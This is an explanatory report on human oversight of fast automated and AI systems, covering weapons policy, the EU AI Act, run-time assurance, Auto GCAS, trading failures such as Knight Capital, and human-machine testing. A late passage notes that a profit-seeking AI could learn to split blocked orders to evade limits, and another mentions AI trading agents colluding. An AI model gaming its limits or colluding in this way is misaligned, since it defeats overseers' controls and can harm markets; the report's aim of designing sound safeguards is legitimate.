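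Learning software makes it difficult for the team leader to accept responsibility for the system. The leader no longer chooses which part does which task, and a part that has learned since its last task may behave in a way that the rest of the system does not predict. The display may also adapt to the leader, but it must still show everything the leader needs to know to accept that responsibility.

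Gillespie's solution is a hierarchy that resembles a military chain of command. Each unit, whether a person or a machine, reports to one unit above it and has an "authorised power", the range of actions it may take without referring the decision to that unit. Before acting, a unit predicts the consequences of several plans, ranks them, and checks whether the best one is within its authorised power. If no plan is, it switches to a fail-safe plan and informs the unit above. Learning software may propose plans, but it cannot extend its own limits.

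In one of Gillespie's examples, a robot cares for an elderly person at home. The elderly person leads the team, and the health-care provider that leases out the robot is responsible for maintaining and updating it. The robot may offer medicine but must not force the person to take it, because that would legally be assault. This limit applies however the team divides its other tasks.

The scheme makes responsibility easier to trace because someone must set each limit in advance. Gillespie accepts that the leader cannot question every decision and suggests that the system refer certain critical actions to the leader before carrying them out. But a referral helps only if the leader has time to respond. If the hospital's agent refers its decision to an analyst who has two seconds, the outcome depends on what the agent does by default when no answer comes. Leaving a server connected during a real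 attack could be as harmful as disconnecting it during an update. Whoever chooses the default therefore makes the important decision, possibly years before the event.

Gillespie also summarises a simpler approach from the English and Scottish Law Commissions, which advise governments on legal reform. They consider levels of automation legally meaningless for cars. If a vehicle is autonomous, the organisations that supply and maintain its driving system are responsible; otherwise, the driver is. This protects people in autonomous cars from becoming crumple zones, but not the driver of a less automated car that requests a takeover half a second before it leaves its lane.

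### Directive 3000.09 and the dispute over its definitions

Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 text requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

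Officials often describe the policy as requiring a human in the loop. In June 2026, a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose job had included updating the directive, had already called such a requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The defence official also said that responsibility for lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". That statement concerns legal and role responsibility, and it can be true even if the operator had no causal influence on a strike.

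On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then to review it every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn about the risks of a rapid rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce those risks if a revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited people's ability to exercise judgement.

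Much of the dispute is about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The 2023 text defines it as a weapon that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets with no further action from its operator. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that this definition depends mainly on the operator's role, not on how advanced the technology is. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, objects that people still apply the definition mostly to drones and munitions, while the decision to strike is moving into the software that directs them. It proposes extending the definition to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

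Others want smaller changes. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours an update but notes that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Horowitz told NOTUS that the existing directive was meant to adapt to new technology and that he was not very worried about a revision. Human Rights Watch (2023) had wanted much more: transparent reviews of these weapons, limited use of waivers, national laws and an international treaty.

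CSIS is right that software can make the decision that matters, but its definition would still miss a case like Minab, where software recommended targets and people approved them. That approval counts as human intervention even if the approver had no time to check anything. The directive also excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it would not cover a military version of the hospital's agent.

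A Senate committee's draft bill would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require designs that let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But NOTUS points out that the bill does not specify what such judgment would look like.

### What the EU AI Act requires

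The EU AI Act covers civilian systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. It is more specific than the US directive about what a supervisor must be able to do, but it does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Where appropriate and proportionate, supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

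The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Whether people can comply when they have no time

A weapon can meet the wording of Directive 3000.09 even if its operator has a negative time margin, because people can exercise judgement before they activate it. A ship's commander, for example, might decide where the missile defence system may fire, at what kinds of objects and for how long. This is real judgement if the commander understands how the system behaves and what else might fly through the area, such as an airliner. But the directive calls for "appropriate" levels of judgement without setting a minimum,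 so it is hard to show that a commander has exercised too little.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force, because otherwise the operator can end up approving strikes without judging them. Commanders could obtain waivers, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. The proposal would prevent the fastest automatic approvals, but five seconds is not enough to check whether a building is still a military site. In the driving simulator, half of the drivers with nothing else to do needed more than about 4.6 seconds just to take over. A better rule would set the minimum by timing operators on the actual task.

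Article 14 is harder to satisfy because it requires effective oversight while the system is in use. A person with a negative time margin cannot override an action before it happens, but may still be able to reverse it or stop the system from repeating it. Whether an action can be reversed depends on its effects. A recruiter can reconsider an applicant whom the software wrongly rejected last week, but an operator cannot undo an injury that a system has caused.

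A stop button limits further harm only if someone presses it soon enough. If a system makes ten decisions a second and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice a fault and stop it, the system will make 300 more decisions in that time. Whether this counts as effective oversight should depend on how harmful those decisions are. The Act requires oversight to be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A provider might argue that limits built into the system make up for a slow supervisor. Courts have not tested that argument because the duties have not yet taken effect.

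Article 26 doesn't mention time, although "necessary support" could reasonably include enough staff. Even a well-trained reviewer with full authority cannot oversee a system that produces five times as many recommendations as they can read. In that case the deployer, not the reviewer, would have failed to arrange proper oversight.

Article 14 comes closest to a staffing rule for AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. If a system produces 60 matches an hour and each person takes two minutes to check a match, the deployer needs four people working without a break. With only two, it could act on at most half of the matches under the rule.

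## Safeguards that act without waiting for a person

When a supervisor's time margin is negative, nobody can stop a wrong action as it happens. But people can decide in advance what the machine must never do, and build a simpler mechanism to enforce those limits. The limits define the machine's operating envelope, the conditions within which it may act by itself. Much of the responsibility then moves to whoever sets them.

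### Run-time assurance

Engineers call one general method run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe it as a filter between a main controller and the machine it steers. The main controller can be a human pilot, a neural network or any other system that nobody can fully verify. The filter repeats the same steps throughout operation:

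1. A monitor reads the machine's current state and the main controller's next command.
2. It predicts where that command would take the machine, and checks whether a backup controller could still keep it safe from there.
3. If so, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If not, a switch replaces it with the backup's command, such as full braking.
5. The main controller gets control back once a release condition is met.

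The second step matters because a machine can be out of danger now and still be certain to crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. A vehicle at speed v and distance d from an obstacle is safe only if

vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ d

where τ is the delay before the brakes act and a is how hard they slow it.

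Suppose a warehouse robot is 4 metres from a shelf and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. If the brakes act instantly, the robot can stop in time from speeds of up to 4 metres per second. If an automatic backup takes half a second to apply them, the limit falls to about 3.1. If a person takes two seconds to apply them, the limit is just over 1.6. The robot can therefore travel almost twice as fast with the automatic backup as with a person braking. A warehouse without a reliable automatic brake could still rely on a human supervisor if it slowed the robot down.

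Engineers can work out all the safe states beforehand, or the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step. Working them out beforehand saves computing time but becomes impractical for complicated machines. Simulation works better in changing surroundings, though its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

If the backup controller returns control as soon as the machine is safe again, the main controller may head straight back to the limit of safe operation, and control will switch back and forth between them. A "latched" backup keeps control until a separate condition holds, such as a clear path ahead or a person's approval.

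*Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777. A secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 works alongside the complex main controller and keeps the aircraft within the envelope of that simpler design.

This design lets engineers concentrate their strictest checks on the monitor, the switch and the backup, without repeating them each time someone retrains the main controller. Commercial aviation requires some failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through flight testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, so such testing cannot feasibly show that a neural network meets the requirement.

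However, the guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the machine, so the monitor may switch too late if the robot's brakes are worn or its distance sensor is wrong. The backup also needs somewhere safe to take the machine. A car can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, perhaps in a circle over clear ground. Hobbs and colleagues intend the method to add to confidence in the main controller, and still expect some evidence that the controller is safe on its own.

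### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force uses run-time assurance to stop fighter pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes and says the system can prevent 98% of them. Pilots may lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented, or concentrate so much on a target that they don't notice the ground approaching.

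The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now. It compares that path, plus a safety buffer, with a digital map of the terrain. If the buffered path meets the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

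Auto GCAS waits until almost the last moment because pilots often fly low on purpose. To find out how long it could wait, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers then measured how much time was left before it would have been too late to avoid the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so an automatic recovery should not annoy them.

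The designers put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance, though it seems strange for a safety system. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, start one themselves or turn the system off. For low flying, they can also choose a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection.

False activations were a serious concern in testing. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary automatic recovery, or "fly-up", would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. If one pilot in five did so, a system that could prevent 98% of crashes would prevent only about 78%. The designers therefore required accurate terrain data and blocked automatic recoveries during landing and refuelling. They also blocked recoveries when a supporting part had failed, since a faulty navigation unit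 might otherwise cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor called three times over the radio and a recorded voice warned about the altitude, but the unconscious pilot could not respond to either. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that rate of descent, a recovery four seconds later would have been too late.

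The highest published count comes from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, whose *Auto GCAS* page credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. AFRL's page gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Neither page is dated, so the total may now be higher. Counting a save requires judging what would otherwise have happened, but this is easy when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive.

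Some civil aircraft also have automatic rescue systems. AIAA's *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026) relays a CBS News report on a twin-engine plane in Colorado whose pilots reported losing cabin pressure. The Autoland system activated itself, took control and landed the plane.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 is close to an ideal case for a safeguard that acts without waiting for a person. Terrain stays where the map shows it, engineers understand how the aircraft flies, and climbing is nearly always the safer choice when a crash is imminent. Safeguards for markets and computer networks have none of these advantages.

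### The flash crash and trading halts

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. A joint report by US market regulators found that a large investor's program had been selling about $4.1 billion worth of futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of share prices. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading firms began passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

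The futures stopped falling when an automatic mechanism at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. That was too short for most people to work out what was happening, but long enough to interrupt the machines' reactions to one another and let buyers return. The pause did not cover individual shares, many of which kept falling, and a few traded for a cent.

Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares and tightened the rules for the whole market. Trading in all US shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20%, the market closes until the next day.

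These halts have a mixed record. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and the market reopened each time without another flash crash. But on 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 separate halts in shares and funds added to the confusion, because traders could not easily tell what a fund was worth when some of the shares it held had stopped trading.

### Knight Capital

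Trading halts protect a market from a general collapse, but they may do nothing about a single firm's faulty software. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 when its software malfunctioned. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened.

Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. When the firm updated this program, a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the signal that activated it. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that the old code needed to detect when an order was complete, so the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

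Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, did not show the limits that applied, and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff tried to fix the software while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there too.

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, which grew by an average of $2.5 million a second. An automatic stop at the account's limit would have halted trading within about a second. Even a stop at $100 million would have halted it in roughly 40 seconds, and Knight would have lost about $7 million if losses grew in line with the positions.

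People had time to prevent the accident before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error in the program. Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The e-mail that mattered is easy to pick out in hindsight. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an engineer's blog post, warns against treating the SEC's order as a full account of the accident. The order sets out which rules Knight broke but explains much less about why its staff's choices seemed sensible at the time. That gap is a good reason to doubt that more diligent staff would have been enough, and it strengthens the case for an automatic limit, which doesn't depend on anyone spotting the right e-mail.

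### Limits on orders and kill switches

In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that required brokers to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders above preset financial limits. The rule was in force when Knight failed. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, but it had mostly just listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the order program malfunctioned.

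European rules now address this kind of failure. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, lists the checks that trading firms must apply before an order reaches an exchange. A price collar rejects orders too far from the current price. Other limits cap an order's size, the number of messages a firm sends, and how often a strategy can repeat itself. When software splits a large order, firms should check each small order and the running total. Knight's program had no such check on the orders it sent.

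ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A trader can dismiss a soft block, which serves as a warning, but must not be able to override a hard block alone. The distinction mattered in May 2022, when a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices plunged, especially in the Nordic countries.

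The UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined Citigroup £27.7 million for failures in its systems and controls (Rathi, 2026, *Renaissance at market speed*). The regulator found that a trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up without reading all the warnings in it. Hard limits prevented a much larger disaster, but the pop-up failed as a safeguard because it depended on the trader reading it.

Firms also need a kill switch, which cancels a program's outstanding orders and can cut it off from the market. If a person has to press it, it works only as fast as that person reacts. A firm may also keep losing money after its software stops, because it still holds the positions the software took. When Knight stopped its software, it still owned billions of dollars of shares it did not want and had promised to deliver billions more that it did not have.

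Controls still vary between firms. After the Nordic crash, ESMA found that most firms had limits on orders, but that their practices differed and were not always robust. In the UK, an FCA review found that most firms understood the rules but differed widely in how well they followed them, according to CMS's *FCA*, a law firm's summary of the review.

### AI trading agents

Rathi told traders in February 2026 that "at market speed, you can't have a human approving every decision". In June, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, also told central bankers in the speech *Agents of change* that relying on a human in the loop for everything AI agents do was unlikely to be realistic. Breeden asked whether markets need something like a kill switch that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank's governor, Andrew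 Bailey, called for an AI kill switch in September, as Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*.

Much of this concerns the future. The industry standards body FMSB (2026) wrote in February that markets did not yet have highly autonomous AI systems trading with one another unsupervised. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. But the technology is spreading, and Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* reports that some brokers have begun to connect AI agents to their trading platforms.

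ESMA points to a less visible change, in which AI decides what to trade and a conventional algorithm places the orders, often with no human involved. Limits on orders still apply, but the firm has to set them for the full range of decisions the AI might make.

Regulators worry most about many agents acting alike. Agents that react to the same news in the same way could all sell at once while each stays within its own limits. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised this risk in November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Committee member Jonathan Hall also warned that agents could collude and threaten market liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

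Limits inside each firm cannot solve this problem, because it arises between firms. A market-wide kill switch for AI agents might, but it would require a way to identify which orders came from AI. It could also make a crash worse if the agents it stopped were the main buyers. Halting all trading avoids both difficulties, but it also stops people who were trading sensibly. Breeden said the Bank was running simulations with other institutions to find out which features of AI agents make them herd.

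### Cyber defence

Auto GCAS and limits on orders have few opponents, but people disagree about whether software should defend a computer network by itself. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that it should, because attackers who automate everything can work at machine speed and a defender who waits for a person to approve each step will lose.

The article cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. This average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The trackers project that it will reach a minute by 2028. The article adds that human review may achieve little, because reviewers must either redo the machine's work, which loses much of the benefit of using it, or simply sign it off.

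The figures support automatic repairs better than automatic counter-measures, because they measure how soon defenders must fix a known flaw, not how fast they must respond to an attack in progress. If defenders have a day, a person can spend ten minutes approving a fix, and installing it on thousands of machines is likely to take longer than the approval. Those ten minutes matter much more if defenders have only an hour.

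The case against automatic defence is that a mistake can spread just as fast. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many of the crashed machines needed repair by hand. Although the error occurred in routine maintenance rather than in response to an attack, it shows what can happen when defensive software with deep access to computers makes the same mistake everywhere at once. Breeden used the incident as an example of how fixing flaws can itself disrupt banks.

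False alarms are also a problem because real attacks are rare. Suppose one event in 10,000 on a network is an attack, and the software catches 99% of attacks but mistakes 0.1% of harmless events for attacks. Among a million events, it would stop 99 attacks and wrongly block about 1,000 harmless events. Automatic blocking is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than ten times as much harm as a wrong block. This may be true for an office laptop, but it is much less certain for the hospital server in the earlier example. An attacker who understands the software could also trigger it to make the hospital disconnect its own records.

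The Cipher Brief's article suggests treating reversible actions differently from irreversible ones, and contained effects differently from wide ones. The hospital's agent could block the server's connection to the internet while staff in the building could still use patients' records. The block could lift after ten minutes unless an analyst extended it, which would give the analyst more than enough time to decide. A temporary block would limit the harm from a false alert, but someone would have to be on duty to extend it during a real attack.

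UK financial authorities issued a statement on advanced AI and cyber security in May 2026, but Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) finds it unclear whether the FCA expects every financial firm to consider automated defences. The law firm advises clients to record their reasons either way. Waiting for approval is riskier for US Army Cyber Command than for most companies, but a wrong response could also do more damage.

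### What each safeguard needs to know

Some safeguards require much more knowledge in advance than others.

| Safeguard | Example | What people must know in advance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Reject any order above $10 million | Which outcome is unacceptable, and how to measure it | Many small actions can add up to a large one |
| Rate limit | Disconnect at most five servers an hour | How much normal work requires, and how much harm is tolerable | It also slows the response to a real emergency |
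| Delay | Keep deleted files for 30 days | Which actions nobody can undo, and how long a person needs to review them | It achieves nothing if nobody looks |
| Automatic stop or backup | Pull the aircraft up | Which signs show danger, and which state is safe | Stopping may itself cause harm |

A rate limit is useful when people cannot recognise a wrong action in time but can notice afterwards that something is wrong. The most damage it allows is roughly

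actions per hour × greatest harm per action × hours until someone stops the machine

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills. If it is limited to 20 payments an hour of up to £500 each, and staff take two hours to notice a fault, the company can lose at most £20,000, whatever the fault is.

The limit has to be fixed, or at least one the machine cannot change. The program in the flash crash had a kind of rate limit, a target of 9% of trading volume. But its own sales helped raise the volume, so the limit rose as the market fell.

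Delays help only with actions that can wait. A 30-day hold on deleted files requires little beyond extra storage, but an aircraft that must pull up to avoid a crash cannot wait. Delays also give reviewers more work.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

The main objection to all these safeguards is that people can set limits only for failures they have thought of. Knight's history supports this objection. In October 2011, the firm lost nearly $7.5 million after it accidentally used test data to trade in the real market. It fixed that problem but did not look more broadly for other ways it might send out wrong orders. Less than a year later, a different fault cost it about 60 times as much.

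A limit can guard against an outcome even if nobody foresees its cause. Knight could have capped its share purchases to guard against accidentally buying billions of dollars of shares, without foreseeing that a forgotten piece of code would be the cause. Auto GCAS similarly pulls the aircraft up whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or disoriented. Hobbs and colleagues regard a safeguard's independence from the main controller as an important feature of run-time assurance, and this independence makes the method attractive for neural networks, whose failures are hard to predict.

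The argument for safeguards that act without waiting for a person is convincing only where a machine can measure the bad outcome. An aircraft can measure its distance from the ground, but a targeting system cannot directly measure whether a building is a school. A safeguard that relied on the same outdated database as the target list would not have stopped the Minab strike.

A capable machine may also find ways around a limit. ESMA warns that traders might split a blocked order into smaller ones that pass, and an AI system trained to maximise profit could learn to do the same without anyone intending it. A cap on the running total would prevent this, but there may be other workarounds, so it is safer to put the limit in a separate program that the AI cannot change.

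Safeguards can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and enter a forbidden area at the same time. Under one design, the system deals with the most urgent danger first and may cross the boundary as it climbs. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it would cost more and take longer to develop. It would also be harder to trust as a backup, because that trust rests mainly on simplicity.

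These safeguards offer little protection where nobody can define or measure the worst outcome, or find a safe state to fall back on. The Cipher Brief's article accepts that people can then slow the system down or narrow its task until they can review what it does, but raises the concern that this gives a faster opponent the advantage. However, the opponent's speed does not make an unsafe system safer to use.

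## Testing people and machines together

Engineers can test an automatic brake by itself because it works without human action. When a system relies on a person to approve, correct or stop it, testing the machine alone cannot show whether that person will notice its errors or act in time. CNAS (2025), a Washington defence think tank, warns that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations.

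Testing the person and the machine separately doesn't show how well they will perform together, because the team's score can be higher or lower than both of theirs. Suppose an AI that judges whether ground is mined is right 95% of the time on sand and 60% on grass, while a person is right 80% of the time on both. If half the ground is sand, the AI scores 77.5% overall and the person 80%. A team that gives the sand to the AI and the grass to the person scores 87.5%, better than either alone. A team that does the reverse scores 70%, worse than either. If 90% of the ground is sand, the first team scores 93.5%, only slightly better than the AI alone at 91.5%.

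Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, found effects of this kind in a simulation for the Systems Engineering Research Center, a US university network. A ground vehicle had to cross a network of roads that might be mined. A drone scanned the road ahead, a person or an AI classified the footage as clear or not, and a person or an AI chose the next road. The AI was faster, but its performance varied more from one terrain to another. The simulation compared many ways of combining the two, including these:

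| Arrangement | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Human-AI team | Each classified the terrain on which it had done better in the past |
| Human approver | The AI classified the footage and passed cases to the person if its confidence was below a threshold, which fell after each correct AI decision and rose by 20% after the vehicle hit a mine |
| AI on the loop | The person classified the footage, and the AI overrode them only if it disagreed and was more confident by a margin of 10% |
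| Command by veto | The AI chose the road, and the person could reject its choice |
| Executive command | The AI chose the road, and the person told it to be cautious or aggressive |

Singh and Szajnfarber measured how long the vehicle took and how many mines it hit. The results for the combined arrangements did not consistently fall between the human-only and AI-only results. Changing only the person's role altered the results significantly. Small changes in the setting also mattered. When the map grew but the density of mines stayed the same, some arrangements did much better or worse relative to the others.

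The people in this study were also simulated. The approver's trust, for instance, followed the fixed rule in the table, and real people are less consistent. The study is therefore good evidence that the choice of arrangement can matter as much as the quality of the AI, but an army would need a test with real crews to decide which arrangement to use.

### What testers should measure

The Pentagon's AI office published a framework for testing people and machines together in 2024. (The department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).) The framework sets out 13 concepts and groups them by the stages of the observe-orient-decide-act loop, which helps testers locate a failure. A crew that chose the wrong weapon may have missed the warning, misread it, weighed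 it badly or run out of time, and each problem needs a different fix.

The table applies the four stages to a battle manager who picks a weapon from a ranked list. The questions are examples, not the framework's own wording.

| Stage | Question | What testers could record | What they could ask the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Did the crew notice that the weather had changed? | Where they looked, and when | What was the weather over the target? |
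| Orient | Did they understand what it meant for the weapon's sensor? | Whether they opened the sensor's details | Why did the software rank this weapon first? |
| Decide | Did they reject the unsuitable weapon? | Which option they chose | How sure were you? |
| Act | Did they send the order in time? | Seconds from the warning to the order | Did you feel rushed? |

The framework combines records of behaviour with surveys and interviews, because each can mislead by itself. Suppose a crew accepts 95% of the software's recommendations. The records would look the same whether the crew checks the recommendations and agrees with them or never checks. A survey might show that the crew is confident in the software, and an interview might show why. For example, they may believe it would warn them about old intelligence, as some staff believed about Maven before the Minab strike. A tester could have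 exposed that mistake in a few minutes by asking the staff what they expected the software to catch.

Under the framework, testers should also use typical crews instead of "golden crews", hand-picked experts who make a system look better than it will be in ordinary use. If a golden crew misses 5% of the machine's errors and an ordinary crew misses 20%, a test with the golden crew will predict only a quarter of the errors that get through with the ordinary crew. Testing a crew outside its normal training can make people look worse than they normally are in a comparison with software, as probably happened in the third DASH experiment.

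The framework is guidance, so a programme can ignore it without breaking a rule. The same is true of two later Department of Defense guidebooks. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas that developers should test early to avoid costly rework. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that remove human operators or greatly reduce their involvement. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, and guidebooks explain how to do it.

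### Human readiness levels

Programme managers often want a single number to summarise a technology's readiness, and they have long had one in the technology readiness levels that NASA developed in the 1970s. The levels run from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a system proven in use, but a system can reach level 9 and still be nearly impossible to operate well.

Human readiness levels add a matching score for how far a system has been shown to be ready for its users. The idea dates from 2010. Judi See, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, later led more than 30 specialists who turned it into a usable scale, and it became a US national standard, ANSI/HFES 400, in 2021. The draft of that standard, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021), pairs each human level with the technology level of the same number. These are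 the steps that matter most for testing:

| Level | Human readiness | Technology readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Specialists work out what users will need | Experiments show that the critical functions can work |
| 5 | People from outside the design team try a prototype in simulated parts of the mission | Components work in a relevant environment |
| 6 | Representative users work through the full range of tasks, including emergencies, in a realistic simulation | A prototype works in a relevant environment |
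| 7 | Representative users test the final development system where it will be used | A prototype works where it will be used |
| 8 | Representative users succeed with the production system before full production begins | The finished system passes its tests |
| 9 | The intended users operate it while specialists keep monitoring | The system proves itself in real missions |

Before level 5, developers may test with colleagues or students. From level 5, they need people who resemble the real users, and from level 6 they rely more on objective measures, such as errors and response times, than on opinions. Tests should therefore reveal any negative time margin in a fast system by level 6, while designers can still change the system.

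The gap between the two scores matters as much as the scores themselves. The draft rates a human score one level behind the technology score as a moderate risk early in development, and two levels behind as a high risk. At technology level 7, when the design is essentially fixed, a lag of one level is a high risk. A system at technology level 8 and human level 6 carries a very high risk, because by then most changes are too expensive or too late. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards*, See similarly argues that once a design is fixed, developers can do little except train people to cope with it.

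The scale has spread mainly through government. The defence act for 2025 directed the Pentagon to consider the standard and to report the human readiness of all its major programmes, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *2025 NDAA Directs DOD to Report HRL Levels for All Major Programs* (2025). The Pentagon announced in *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (Department of Defense, 2025) that it had adopted the scale. One engineer has applied it to four Army software programmes for directing artillery, and the Federal Aviation Administration is deciding how to use it. At a conference in 2026, See predicted that contractors would adopt the scale too because the Pentagon would write it into their contracts, Aerospace America reports.

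The scale's adoption shows that it is convenient, but not that it prevents accidents. Sandia National Laboratories reports that people on its nuclear weapons programmes thought the scale would be useful and would help them consider users more consistently, but nobody there compared the later accident records of systems with high and low scores. The standard leaves qualified specialists to choose the methods and judge whether a system has reached a level, so two teams could give the same system different scores.

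A system reaches level 9 when people have used it successfully across its whole operating envelope. If the developer then replaces the AI model, that score applies only to the old version. The standard requires specialists to keep monitoring at level 9, but a programme also needs a rule for when an update lowers the score. A reasonable rule would be to drop an updated system to level 6 until representative users have tried it again.

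### Binding rules and the office that checks them

The Pentagon does have a binding rule for AI. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational testing, in which testers try a system under realistic conditions, as well as live-fire tests of how well it survives and destroys. Every test strategy must include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must also examine, among other things:

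- how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for
- whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm
- whether their instructions and other resources are good enough

Some of the manual's other requirements suit AI well. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. Programmes must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. Testers must also support ways to detect changes in the system's data and to return to an earlier version if the system starts to fail.

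The manual is weaker on speed. It defines response time as how quickly the machine responds to its user. The requirement about unexpected behaviour implies that testers should time the user too, but the manual does not require them to compare the time users need with the time available, and it sets no minimum margin between the two. A programme could satisfy the wording by testing users on only a few slow, obvious faults.

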